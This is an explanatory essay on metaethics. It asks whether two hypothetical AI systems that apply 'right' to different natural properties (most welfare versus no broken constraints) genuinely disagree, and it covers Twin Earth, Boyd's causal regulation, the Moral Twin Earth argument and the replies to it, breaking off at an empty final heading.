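# Would two AI systems that track different natural properties with their moral words genuinely disagree?

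## The question, the example and the basic terms

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral words mean, whether there are moral facts, and how anyone could know them. One of its standing problems concerns speakers who use the same moral word to track different things. If "right" refers to one property when one speaker uses it and to another property when someone else does, it is hard to see what the two could disagree about. Yet when such speakers argue, they certainly seem to disagree. Philosophers have mostly discussed the problem using imaginary human communities, but it can also be stated with two AI systems and a little arithmetic.

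Two AI systems, System W and System R, face the same choice. System W applies the word "right" to whichever available option produces the most total welfare. System R applies it to any option that breaks none of a fixed set of constraints, which might include a ban on deceiving people.

| | Units of welfare | Constraints broken | W's verdict | R's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 50 | 1 | right | not right |
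| Option 2 | 46 | 0 | not right | right |

Both systems accept every figure. W grants that option 1 breaks a constraint, and R grants that option 2 means losing four units of welfare. Suppose too that no further evidence or reflection would change either system's verdict. Even if W learned every remaining fact about the options, worked out all the consequences of its principles and considered the best case for R's verdict, it would still call option 1 right. R would likewise still call option 2 right. Whether any real system is like this is an open question.

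Let M be the property of yielding the most welfare among the available options, and C the property of breaking no constraint. Suppose that W's "right" refers to M, because M governs W's use of the word, and that R's "right" refers to C for the same sort of reason. W's assertion "Option 1 is right" is then true if option 1 has M, and R's assertion "Option 1 is not right" is true if option 1 lacks C. Option 1 has M and lacks C, so both assertions are true. Each system already accepts the claim the other is making, so there is no claim in the exchange that one believes and the other denies. Yet they appear to disagree, because one has asserted a sentence and the other has asserted its negation, about the same option and with the same facts in view.

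In a more ordinary case, two systems both apply "right" to whatever yields the most welfare, but one has misread the figure for option 1 as 40. It calls option 2 right, since 46 is more than 40, while the other calls option 1 right. They clearly disagree about which option yields more welfare, and the system that misread the figure would change its verdict if it saw the correct one. The error could be much harder to find, such as a bad model of the consequences, and the case would still be ordinary, because both systems use "right" for the same property and there is a fact about which option has it. The puzzle arises only for W and R, because their difference doesn't come from an error of this kind.

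### Naturalist realism and its rivals

The example is a problem above all for naturalist realism, the view that there are moral facts, that they are largely independent of what anyone thinks, and that they are natural facts open to empirical inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), a fact is independent in this sense if it does not depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes, and natural facts are usually taken to be the kind we can learn about through scientific methods. Philosophers agree on little beyond this rough definition, but it is enough here because M and C both meet it. An investigator could find out by ordinary means how much welfare an action produced and whether it involved deceiving anyone. Someone who identifies moral obligation with the production of happiness is a naturalist in this sense, because happiness is not scientifically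 mysterious.

The main rivals are these:

- Non-naturalists accept objective moral facts but hold that they are a kind of their own, neither natural nor supernatural.
- Supernaturalists take moral facts to be supernatural facts, typically facts about the divine.
- Noncognitivists, including most of the philosophers who now go by the name of expressivists, deny that moral judgements are in the business of aiming at truth; A. J. Ayer thought that "Stealing money is wrong" does roughly the work of "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone.
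- Error theorists hold that moral judgements do aim at truth and always miss, which is how an atheist regards statements about God.
- Non-objectivists, among them many constructivists, accept moral facts but think that they depend on us, as the price of a diamond does and its being carbon does not.
- Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to some person or group, so that one sentence can be true when one speaker utters it and false when another does.

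Relativism is hard to classify. The entry on naturalism groups it with the anti-realist views, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* separates relativism from anti-realism, because someone could believe that different duties bind different castes and that this is an objective fact about the universe. Naturalist realists end up uncomfortably close to that combination of beliefs if they accept the reasoning about M and C. They set out to defend one moral reality, but find that W and R each speak truly about a different part of it.

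The reasoning about M and C does not apply on a noncognitivist view, which holds that the main function of "right" is not to refer to a property. A non-naturalist can hold that W and R both refer to a single non-natural rightness, but must then explain how two systems that use moral words so differently both came to refer to it.

### Reference and metasemantics

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or property it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) approaches it by comparing pairs of sentences. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false. Only the name has changed, so the difference must come from what the names contribute, and the natural suggestion is that each name contributes the man it stands for. Similarly, the predicate "is a Democrat"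 must contribute something that yields a truth for some people and a falsehood for others, and theorists model it as a function from objects to truth-values. On this model, if W's and R's verdicts are both true as each system uses "right", W's "is right" returns "true" for option 1 and "false" for option 2, and R's returns the reverse.

A function of that kind still leaves something out. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and the reverse, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals. Logicians say the two phrases have the same extension. But they differ in meaning, and having a heart is a different property from having a kidney. Similarly, in a world where the option with the most welfare never broke a constraint and every other option did, W and R would always apply the word "right" to the same options, but they would still be tracking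 two properties. The choice between 50 units and 46 is useful because M and C pick out different options there.

Metasemantics is the theory of what makes a word refer to what it does. Semantics, by contrast, assigns meanings to words without explaining how the words got them. In the encyclopedia's analogy, an anthropologist studies the table manners of a distant community. Recording which actions at the table count as rude corresponds to semantics. Explaining what it is about these people that puts those rules in force, rather than others, corresponds to metasemantics.

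The description of W and R covers only what governs their use of "right" and how that use would hold up under reflection. It leaves open what the word refers to. Inferring "W's word refers to M" from "M governs W's use" requires a metasemantic premise, which anyone who rejects the conclusion can challenge. Naturalist realists need some premise that ties moral words to natural properties. The best-known candidate is the philosopher Richard Boyd's causal regulation, a relation in which causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with a word approximately true of a property.

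### Twin Earth

Premises of this kind owe much of their appeal to a thought experiment about water. In *Meaning and Reference*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) asked readers to imagine a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. People there speak English, but the liquid they call "water" has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ fills the lakes and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets, but after some chemistry they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

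Then Putnam moved the story back to 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar1 lives on Earth, and Oscar2 is his counterpart on Twin Earth. They can be exactly alike, down to their feelings and interior monologue. According to Putnam, Oscar1's word "water" still referred to H2O in 1750 and Oscar2's to XYZ, although scientists on the two planets would have needed about fifty years to find this out. What a word refers to therefore does not depend only on what is in the speaker's head.

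Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, sketched a reason to think that "water" already had its modern reference in 1750. Someone who points at a glass and explains "this liquid is called water" means, in effect, that water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, assuming that stuff is the same liquid as most of what the community calls "water". Scientists have to discover what counts as the same liquid, and that may take any amount of time. An English speaker in 1750 might well have called a sample of XYZ "water", and would have been wrong even though nobody alive then could have shown it.

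The story includes both a genuine disagreement and an apparent one. If two Earth speakers in 1750 are shown a glass of XYZ, and one calls it water while the other denies it, they disagree and one of them is wrong, like the two welfare-trackers with the misread figure. After some chemistry lessons, Oscar1 might say "Water is H2O" and Oscar2 might reply "No, water is not H2O". They do not disagree about water, because each is speaking truly about the liquid on his own planet. Once they learn that there are two liquids, they can mark the words with subscripts, or say "your water" and "my water", and they will have nothing left to argue over.

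W and R share their surroundings and differ in what governs their use of a word, whereas the Oscars match on the inside and differ in their surroundings. Still, in both cases, if two speakers' words refer to different things, then sentences that seem to contradict each other may both be true. That seems the correct result for "water" but a much less comfortable one for "right". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this contrast into an objection to naturalist realism with Moral Twin Earth, an imagined planet like ours except that a different natural property regulates the use of moral words there.

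In another of Putnam's examples, by contrast, speakers with quite different abilities and habits share a reference. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on other members of the community who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. A difference in how W and R apply "right" therefore does not by itself prove that they refer to different things.

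### Three things that can look like disagreement

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, use "dispute" for any exchange of words that appears to express a disagreement. They use "disagreement" for a state that can exist between people who never exchange a word. Their example is the twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis and Hegel, who disagree about philosophical method. W and R are certainly in a dispute, but any of several things could explain it.

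A disagreement could be a pair of contradictory beliefs. For example, one traveller might believe that the last train leaves at 11.10 and another that it leaves at 10.40. They cannot both be right, and they can find out who is wrong by checking the timetable.

The disagreement could be a conflict of attitudes or plans. Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat, and one wants it at 18 degrees and the other at 22. They may agree about the present temperature, the heating bill and which of them feels the cold, and still quarrel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, the American philosopher organised all his work in metaethics around the nature of moral disagreement and uncertainty, and he separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, such as the flatmates have. An Oxford University Press chapter summary reports his view that ethical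 arguments usually involve both, and that attitudes may still conflict when people agree on all the facts. Plunkett and Sundell give a test for this kind of conflict that does not mention truth. Two desires conflict if satisfying one rules out satisfying the other, and two plans conflict if carrying out one rules out carrying out the other. A difference in taste is not enough, because if each flatmate had a separate radiator, their preferences would differ as much as before but would no longer conflict.

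Or the dispute could be merely verbal. The classic example is William James's story, found in *Introduction to William James*, of a camping party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and it keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The campers disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if the phrase means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Chalmers proposes in *Verbal Disputes* that a dispute is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and the rest of their quarrel arises wholly from that disagreement. Agreeing on the meaning should then end the quarrel.

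Two of Chalmers's refinements matter for W and R. The first is that a dispute can be pointless even when both sides use their words with the same reference. Suppose both campers intend "go round" in whatever sense their community gives it, and the community has only one. Then their words mean the same thing and one camper asserts exactly what the other denies, but the argument is still pointless. The second is that some disputes about words matter a great deal. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question at one level, but the answer can change how a whole community treats the act.

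The test used on the campers can also be applied to W and R. If "welfare-best" and "constraint-free" replace the word "right", the two systems agree that option 1 is welfare-best and that option 2 is constraint-free. If they have nothing else to disagree about, the dispute was merely verbal. The obvious objection is that somebody still has to choose, and the systems have not agreed which option anyone *should* take. But W may use "should" for M and R may use it for C, just as they did with "right". Much of the philosophical disagreement here is about whether the objection identifies a real remaining issue or only repeats the old one in a new word.

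### The possible answers

- Yes: both systems refer to the same property with "right", although they apply the word differently, so at least one of them has a false moral belief.
- Yes, although they refer to different properties: the dispute conveys some further disagreement, for instance about how people ought to use the word "right".
- No: W and R talk past each other, as the two Oscars would about water.
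- Yes, but the disagreement is about what to do: W and R favour choices that cannot both be carried out, whatever their words refer to.

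## How naturalist realists connect moral words to properties

### Moore's argument and the example of water

The simplest way to connect "good" to a natural property would be to define it, for instance as "maximises pleasure". In 1903 G. E. Moore gave an argument that convinced many philosophers that every definition of this sort fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it for any natural property N, such as doing as much as possible for human welfare. A competent speaker can agree that something is N, ask without confusion whether it is good, and be unsure of the answer. But if "good" meant N, this would be like asking whether what is N is N. In the version that Brogaard and Slote (2022) discuss in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, anyone can doubt that pleasure is good, though nobody can doubt that pleasure is pleasure. Moore called such questions open and concluded that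 goodness is a simple, non-natural property.

System R, for example, grants that option 1 yields the most welfare but denies that option 1 is right, and this doesn't look like a failure to learn English.

Naturalists now mostly reply that Moore's argument shows something about words and nothing about properties. Water is H2O and heat is molecular motion, but nobody thinks that "water" can be defined as "composed of H2O molecules", as Horgan and Timmons (1996) point out in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. Before chemists discovered that water was H2O, the question of whether it was would have been as open as Moore's. Since there was only one substance all along, an open question can't show that there are two properties. Goodness might similarly be a natural property whose nature people have to discover.

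This reply removes an obstacle, but it doesn't tell us which property "good" refers to, or why. For that the naturalist needs a metasemantics.

### Boyd's condition for reference

Boyd, one of the philosophers known as the Cornell realists, developed a theory of reference for scientific terms and applied it to moral terms in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). Roughly, a term refers to the kind or property that causally regulates its use, so that what people say with the term tends to become approximately true of that kind or property. He adds that using the term must give the community significant access to that property "and not to other kinds".

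Boyd lists three typical mechanisms, and the word "gold" shows how they work together. People recognise gold by its colour, weight and resistance to acid, and these procedures are fairly accurate in easy cases. They pass on beliefs about gold that are roughly true, such as that it doesn't rust. When in doubt, they defer to experts, such as assayers. If someone calls a lump of pyrite "gold", one of these mechanisms will probably expose the mistake eventually. Over the centuries, what people say about gold therefore becomes truer of one particular metal. On Boyd's view, that is why the word refers to that metal, and did so long before anyone knew what set it apart from other metals.

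Brogaard and Slote describe Boyd's theory differently, as one on which a word refers through a chain of speakers leading back to its first use. The American philosopher Saul Kripke explained proper names in that way. Boyd's own condition depends on which property the practice tends to get right over time and does not mention a first use. Two groups could therefore inherit a word from the same ancestors and still come to refer to different things with it.

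People can also meet this condition while being wrong about a great deal. Boyd's examples are Newtonian physicists and biologists before Darwin. The physicists were talking about mass although they were badly wrong about space and time, and the biologists were talking about species although they attributed the adaptations of living things to God's direct planning. Boyd also holds that two communities may define a term differently and still refer to the same thing.

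### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Boyd then needed a property that could plausibly regulate the word "good". He started from human needs, some physical or medical and others psychological or social. The psychological and social needs probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and intellectual work, and physical recreation. Which needs belong on the list is an empirical question, and he thought it might be a hard one.

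The goods that satisfy these needs tend to occur together and, at least in moderation, support one another. For example, people with friends find it easier to cooperate, and cooperation leads to friendships. Boyd suggests that social arrangements such as mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, courtesy and access to education also help to keep the goods together. He calls this self-maintaining unity homeostasis, the term biologists use for the way a body keeps its temperature steady. On his account, the whole cluster of goods and the mechanisms that hold it together define moral goodness. An action or policy is good to the extent that it helps to bring about those goods or strengthens those mechanisms.

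He compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, performance, comfort and durability can conflict, but a good designer balances them, and a better one finds improvements that allow more of each.

Properties of this kind have no strict definition. Boyd's model is health. A person can have some features of health and lack others, and even complete medical knowledge might not settle whether that person is healthier than someone else. He thinks some moral questions likewise have no determinate answer. He argues that a realist can accept this because biologists accept the same indeterminacy about populations that are halfway to becoming a new species.

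Boyd's best evidence that this cluster regulates our use of "good" comes from translation. We decide that a word in an unfamiliar language is a moral word because its speakers use it to discuss what helps and harms people. Boyd also thinks that evolution and human psychology explain why people can recognise many of their own and other people's needs.

Boyd's theory faces an obvious class of counterexamples. In the sixteenth century, for instance, many people believed in the divine right of kings, and the well-being of kings and aristocrats presumably governed that moral talk. Boyd accepts this explanation but argues that it presupposes his theory. He says that telling people the king had a right to rule would have been useless as propaganda unless talk of rights had some real connection, in other contexts, with the needs of ordinary people. This reply explains how a class could profit from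 a distorted use of a moral word, but it is less clear that it shows what the word referred to. The propaganda would work just as well if people merely believed that talk of rights was connected with their needs.

Boyd offered the cluster as a worked example and did not claim to have proved any of this. He thought defenders of other moral theories could use the same account of reference. He admitted that his defence depends on optimistic empirical claims, chiefly that human goods support one another in the way he describes.

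### Brink, Railton and Jackson

David Brink, another Cornell realist, was more explicit about what sort of property goodness might be. A functional property is one that a thing has because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Being a mousetrap is a functional property, since a trap can use a spring or glue. In the passages Horgan and Timmons quote from *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness* (1984), Brink suggests that moral properties are functional properties whose role is to contribute to the maintenance and flourishing of human beings, which covers survival, other basic needs, wants and distinctively human capacities. Many different physical arrangements could fill this role. The right role depends on which moral theory best fits all our other beliefs, moral and non-moral. Brink held in the same paper that judging theories by this fit could in principle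 resolve any genuine moral dispute.

Horgan and Timmons show how a theory could fix a role like this. Suppose the best moral theory contained only two claims about justice: just institutions reduce resentment, and people who live under just institutions tend to defend them. Delete the word "just" and put a variable in its place:

*X institutions reduce resentment, and people who live under X institutions tend to defend them.*

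Justice is then the property of having some feature or other that makes this true. A real theory would be far longer, and its many links between moral and non-moral words would narrow down what could play the part of X. They combine this with Boyd's account to form the thesis that each moral term refers to the single functional property that causally regulates how humans use it.

Brogaard and Slote report that Brink later changed his account of regulation. In the later version, moral terms refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another.

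Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, identified rightness with what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. He based this on an account of what is good for an individual. In his example, Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist, can choose between milk and water, and water would make him feel better whether or not he believes it. Lonnie can learn this from experience, so facts about his good can help explain how his choices change.

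The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed moral functionalism, which *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* treats as an alternative to the causal theory. Jackson starts from the network of moral opinions that ordinary people would hold after debating and improving their current ones. He holds that moral words refer to whichever descriptive properties fill the roles in that network. He therefore gives less weight than Boyd to causal history and more to what speakers would accept on reflection.

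### Why people with opposed outlooks can disagree

These theories give naturalists a good explanation of ordinary moral disagreement. Suppose one physicist thinks that electrons travel round the nucleus in neat orbits and another thinks they don't. Both use "electron" to refer to the same thing, because electrons have regulated their use of the word through the same sorts of experiments and instruments. The physicists therefore disagree, and at least one of them is wrong. If "electron" meant whatever fitted the speaker's theory, they would be talking about different things and their dispute would be merely verbal.

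Suppose two people argue about whether it is wrong to charge interest on loans. One appeals to scripture and the other to economics, and they would define "wrong" quite differently. If human well-being has regulated how both traditions use their moral words, they are still talking about the same property, and at least one of them is mistaken about it, unless the question has no determinate answer. This explanation is more useful the more deeply their opinions differ, because if a speaker's opinions determined what a word refers to, people with very different opinions would be referring to different properties and so wouldn't disagree.

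Boyd expects some of these disputes to last. Two traditions may have started with different approximations to the truth, and each has its own history and has been distorted by class interest in its own way. At a given time they might share no method for settling a dispute, though it could still have an objective answer. Boyd also thinks that agreement on all non-moral matters, including theological ones, would remove almost all moral disagreements in ordinary life. He says little in the essay to support this large claim about human beings beyond an appeal to careful philosophical examination.

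Toward the end of the essay, Boyd describes how his optimism could prove wrong. Human goods might fall into two stable arrangements that cannot be combined. Each could support a morality, but each would neglect some goods that the other protects. People who argued about morality would then often be following different arrangements without realising it, and would need to distinguish two senses of their moral words. Boyd grants that this would refute moral realism as people ordinarily understand it. But he maintains that each community would still be investigating something that did not depend on its beliefs in the way that would trouble a realist.

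### Street's objection and Williamson's reply

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that a naturalist who accepts this sort of result is no longer a realist. Suppose our evaluative attitudes track one natural property, N, which we call "good", while another community's track a different property, N\*, which they call "good". A naturalist might say that our actual attitudes have permanently fixed the reference of our word. N would then still be good even if we cared about N\* instead, just as water would still be H2O if XYZ had filled the lakes. But the other community can say the same about N\*. According to Street, the two communities are then "simply talking past each other", and no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is better. A genuine realist, in her view, has to hold that the communities mean the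 same thing by "good" and that there is a fact about which property it is.

That realist then has to face Street's main argument. Natural selection has strongly influenced what we value by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street sees no reason why this process should have led us to the correct answer about which property goodness is.

Timothy Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, rejects the first part of her case, and he repeats his reply in *Good as Usual* (2025). He separates two questions: whether a sentence could have meant something else, and whether what it actually states depends on us. If people had used the numeral "2" for the number three, the sentence "E = mc²" would have stated something false, but nobody concludes from this that physics depends on our minds. Likewise, if our word "good" refers to N and theirs refers to N\*, then "N is good"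 is true when we say it, "N\* is good" is true when they say it, and neither truth depends on anyone's attitudes.

Williamson rewrites Street's complaint so that it is about water. Putnam's two Oscars talk past each other in the same way, and no standard independent of their surroundings makes either sense of "water" the better one. Williamson says this shows at most that the two words are parochial, in that each refers to something of merely local interest. It doesn't cast doubt on chemistry, and a claim about a parochial property can be true without qualification. His other example is a successful hunt, which is good for the leopard and bad for the impala, and both of these are plain facts.

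Williamson's reply succeeds on Street's original definition of realism, which requires only that some evaluative truths hold independently of our evaluative attitudes. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees, though he thinks that it leaves open what to do. But to get this result, Williamson denies that the two communities disagree on these points, and he says outright that any appearance of disagreement is an illusion. He also acknowledges that many philosophers think moral words can't be parochial, because morality is supposed to apply to everyone. Those philosophers wanted realism to provide not only independence from attitudes but also a single subject on which any two moral thinkers, however different, could be right or wrong.

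### What Boyd's condition implies for W and R

Boyd wrote mainly about "good", but his condition covers terms in general, so it applies to "right" as W and R use it. W recognises right options by comparing welfare totals. If it has misread a figure or used a poor model of the consequences, better information will bring its verdicts closer to the truth about M, the property of yielding the most welfare. It would defer to an expert on welfare, and the beliefs about rightness that it passed on to other systems would be roughly true of M. R checks each option against its list of constraints. Better information, for example about what counts as deception, will bring its verdicts closer to the truth about C, the property of breaking no constraint. Nothing in either system tends to make its verdicts truer of the other's property.

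Boyd might argue that both systems use "right" to refer to the cluster. Welfare and honesty both seem to belong to it, so perhaps W and R are like two moral theorists who give different weights to parts of the same good. Boyd explains disputes between the major ethical theories in this way. But the explanation works here only if the cluster as a whole regulates both systems' use of "right", so that each tends to correct its verdicts when they depart from it. If W learned that honesty does more for welfare than it had thought, it would raise its estimate for option 2, and would call option 2 right if the new total exceeded 50, but it would still be tracking M. R would not change its verdict on option 1 however much welfare was at stake.

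So on Boyd's condition, W's "right" refers to M and R's "right" refers to C, as required for both verdicts on option 1 to be true.

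## The Moral Twin Earth argument

### Hare's missionary

Boyd's condition ties a word's reference to the property that a group's use of the word tends, over time, to describe accurately. The English philosopher R. M. Hare had already described a case in 1952 that makes this look doubtful for "good". Baker's *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning* retells the case. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and begins to translate their language, which happens to have words that sound exactly like "good" and "bad". The missionary thinks it good to be helpful and humble and to forgive one's enemies, but the cannibals call all of this "bad". They call it "good" to enslave rivals, dominate other people and collect many skulls. Yet they recommend, choose and reward whatever they call "good", just as the missionary does.

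If the missionary translated the cannibals' "good" as "bad", he would have to conclude that they agree with him when they call an act of treachery "good". Baker thinks it is more natural to translate the word as "good" and conclude that the cannibals have very different views about what is good.

Colour words work differently. If the islanders called all green things "red" and all red things "green", a translator would assume that the two words had swapped meanings, not that the islanders had strange opinions about colour. The usual rule, as Baker puts it, is that two words mean the same only if competent speakers apply them to roughly the same things. "Good" seems to be an exception. The cannibals' word and the missionary's share a practical role, which is to help guide choice, praise, blame and planning.

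A naturalist like Boyd could still explain the case by saying that human needs regulate the word "good" on the island too, and that the cannibals are badly wrong about those needs, as biologists before Darwin were about species. Horgan and Timmons designed an example that rules out this explanation.

### The two planets

Horgan and Timmons presented Moral Twin Earth in three papers of 1991 and 1992, and in 1996 they added a version with Martians. Their target is a pair of theses that they find in Boyd:

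- The causal regulation thesis is that for each moral term there is one natural property that, alone, causally regulates how humans use the term.
- Causal semantic naturalism is that each moral term rigidly designates this property. A term designates something rigidly if it picks out that same thing even when we talk about how the world might have been, as "water" does.

Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, objects that Boyd would reject this wording because he thinks whole clusters of properties regulate moral words. The correction is fair to Boyd, but the argument still works, because Horgan and Timmons can describe two planets where different clusters regulate moral words.

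Horgan and Timmons use two moral theories to specify the two properties. Tc is a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their results, and Td is a deontological theory, which judges them at least partly by duties or constraints. Each theory is detailed enough that only one property can play the part of "right" in it. The property that plays this part in Tc regulates people's use of "right" on Earth, and the property that plays it in Td regulates people's use of the word on Moral Twin Earth.

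The planets are otherwise much alike. Twin Earthers deliberate about what is "right", praise people who do it and blame people who don't. A visitor from Earth would be strongly inclined to translate their word "right" as our "right".

Suppose the visitor and a local hear about a woman who broke a promise to her brother because she could do slightly more good elsewhere. The visitor says she did the right thing, and the local says she didn't. We could treat "right" like "water" in Putnam's story and say that each speaks truly about a different property. Or we could say that they mean the same thing by "right" and have different moral beliefs. Horgan and Timmons think the second description is plainly the natural one.

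### The argument in four premises

Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, sets the reasoning out in numbered steps that go by way of the meaning of moral terms. Since he takes meaning here to be reference, the argument can be shorter:

1. A moral word refers to the natural property that alone causally regulates its use among the speakers in question.
2. The property that regulates "right" on Earth is different from the property that regulates "right" on Moral Twin Earth.
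3. If "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, then an Earthling who calls an action right and a Twin Earther who denies that it is right do not genuinely disagree.
4. They do genuinely disagree.

These four premises cannot all be true. Premises 1 and 2 imply that "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. Premise 3 then implies that the two speakers do not genuinely disagree, which contradicts premise 4. So anyone who accepts premises 2, 3 and 4 must reject premise 1, as Horgan and Timmons do.

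Premise 1 is causal semantic naturalism, extended from humans to Twin Earthers. Naturalists can hardly object to the extension, because they took their account of moral terms from a general theory of reference, and that theory should hold for Twin Earthers as well. Premise 2 is a stipulation, so it needs only to be coherent.

Premise 4 rests on a judgement about an imagined conversation. Horgan and Timmons treat such judgements as empirical evidence about meaning, much as linguists use native speakers' sense of what is grammatical as evidence about syntax. They think this evidence can be overridden but is often very strong. Some philosophers doubt that judgements about this case deserve so much trust.

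Later replies differ in which premise they deny:

- Philosophers who think that "right" refers to the same property on both planets deny premise 1. They accept the conclusion about causal semantic naturalism and look for another theory of reference. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, is one of them.
- Those who think that people can disagree while referring to different things deny premise 3. Geirsson does so, and so do Plunkett and Sundell.
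- Premise 4 is the one to deny for anyone who thinks that the two speakers talk past each other. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several critics recommend this course to realists.

*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) offers realists three arguments. Two challenge the judgement behind premise 4. The third keeps naturalism about moral judgements but adds expressivism about the last "ought" before action. On that view, premise 3 is false if a conflict in those final "oughts" counts as genuine disagreement. Horgan and Timmons, by contrast, accept premises 2 to 4 and conclude that moral words don't work by referring to natural properties.

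### Moore's question again

One of the 1992 papers also presents the argument as a repair of Moore's open question argument. Naturalists had answered Moore that "Is H2O water?" was once an open question too. According to Horgan and Timmons, competent speakers will treat that question as closed once they assume that H2O causally regulates their use of "water". But if the same speakers assume that pleasure causally regulates their use of "good", they can still wonder whether pleasure is good. Moral words therefore don't seem to have the same kind of semantics as "water".

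Sayre-McCord calls this version misleading at best. The claim that causal regulation fixes what "water" refers to is a philosophical hypothesis, and someone can speak perfect English without believing it. Such a person could learn that H2O regulates the use of "water" and still treat it as an open question whether water is H2O. He grants that any theory of reference has to explain speakers' judgements about what their words refer to. His criticism does not affect the four-premise argument, which depends on whether the visitor and the local disagree, not on which questions competent speakers treat as closed.

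### Martian minds and the charge of chauvinism

In the 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons accuse naturalist realists of "chauvinistic conceptual relativism". The charge depends on distinguishing two kinds of relativism.

Standard relativism lets speakers share a concept while some hidden parameter varies. If Jones says "The national president is a crook" and Smith says "The national president is not a crook", both may be right, because they may be talking about the presidents of different nations. Conceptual relativism is the more drastic claim that two groups use a term with meanings so different that neither group can translate the other's. Horgan and Timmons accept either kind of relativism where it fits, such as conceptual relativism about "water" on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth. A relativist treatment of a term becomes chauvinistic when it implies that people don't disagree when they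 really do. It then ties the term's meaning too closely to how one group uses it.

They take the idea from the philosophy of mind. The identity theory, in the form they discuss, equates each type of mental state with a type of brain state. Martians whose minds were organised exactly like ours but who were made of silicon would have none of our brain states, so on the identity theory they would have no beliefs or desires. Most people would say they obviously had both. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, have long used this example against the identity theory.

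Horgan and Timmons use the example against psychofunctionalists, the functionalists who hold that the complete scientific psychology of human beings, Th, defines words such as "belief" and "desire". All of everyday psychology could apply to Martians, who would, for example, generally do what they think will get them what they want. But their complete psychology, Tm, could still differ from ours in its finer detail, perhaps in the laws of memory. Since the Martians' states wouldn't fit Th exactly, psychofunctionalists would have to deny that Martians have beliefs in our sense of the word. That is the same chauvinism they criticised in identity theorists.

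The moral case has the same structure. Suppose all humans would accept Tc if they thought ideally well about morality. Horgan and Timmons grant this for the sake of argument, though they don't believe it at all. Suppose also that Martians who thought equally well would accept Td, and that neither species' use of moral words tracks the properties that the other's theory picks out. If Boyd and Brink are right, "right" in English and the corresponding Martian word differ in meaning, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth. But Horgan and Timmons argue that if the two species lived and traded with each other, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. A theory that includes human moral standards in the meaning of "right" would make those arguments impossible.

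This charge can't replace the evidence for premise 4, because relativism is chauvinistic only if the parties really disagree. The comparison with minds gives philosophers who reject the identity theory because of the silicon Martians a reason to treat the moral case the same way. But the two cases differ in a way that favours the naturalist. Everyday psychology supplies a rough description of belief that fits both humans and Martians, so "belief" can refer to the same thing in both species. It is much less clear that any rough description of rightness could do the same for Tc and Td.

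### Putnam and Nozick

Horgan and Timmons think humans probably already differ from one another as the two species do. Their example comes from a 1981 book in which Putnam describes a colleague who held that all government spending on welfare is morally impermissible. Horgan and Timmons identify the colleague as the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. On this view, even the public school system is wrong. If abolishing it left poor children illiterate, that would be very bad, but it would be a problem for private charity. Putnam found the premises behind this view, such as an absolute right to property, counterintuitive and poorly supported. Nozick thought Putnam was in the grip of a paternalistic philosophy insensitive to individual rights.

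Putnam and Nozick had both thought hard about the implications of their views and knew the relevant facts. Horgan and Timmons admit that it would be hard to prove that either had finished reflecting, but they think it would be desperate to insist that a little more reflection would have brought the two together. They find it more plausible that Putnam's moral standards fit one theory and Nozick's another. If so, different properties probably regulated their uses of "wrong", and causal semantic naturalism implies that they were not contradicting each other when they argued about welfare spending.

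This example has an advantage over Moral Twin Earth because the dispute actually happened. Sayre-McCord adds similar examples. Followers of John Rawls call institutions just if they more or less conform to his two principles of justice, some utilitarians look at whether the rules promote overall happiness, and some egalitarians look at how equally goods are distributed. We take all of them to hold competing views about justice.

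But the inference about reference is weaker here than on Moral Twin Earth. Several of Boyd's mechanisms work through a whole community, and Putnam and Nozick learned "wrong" from the same community, while the two planets share none. Putnam and Nozick may therefore have referred to the same thing despite their different standards, as Putnam did when he talked about elms with people who could recognise them. How much this helps the naturalist depends on how far people rely on one another in using moral words. Sayre-McCord notes that people generally defer to others much less about morality than about science.

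### The dilemma about platitudes

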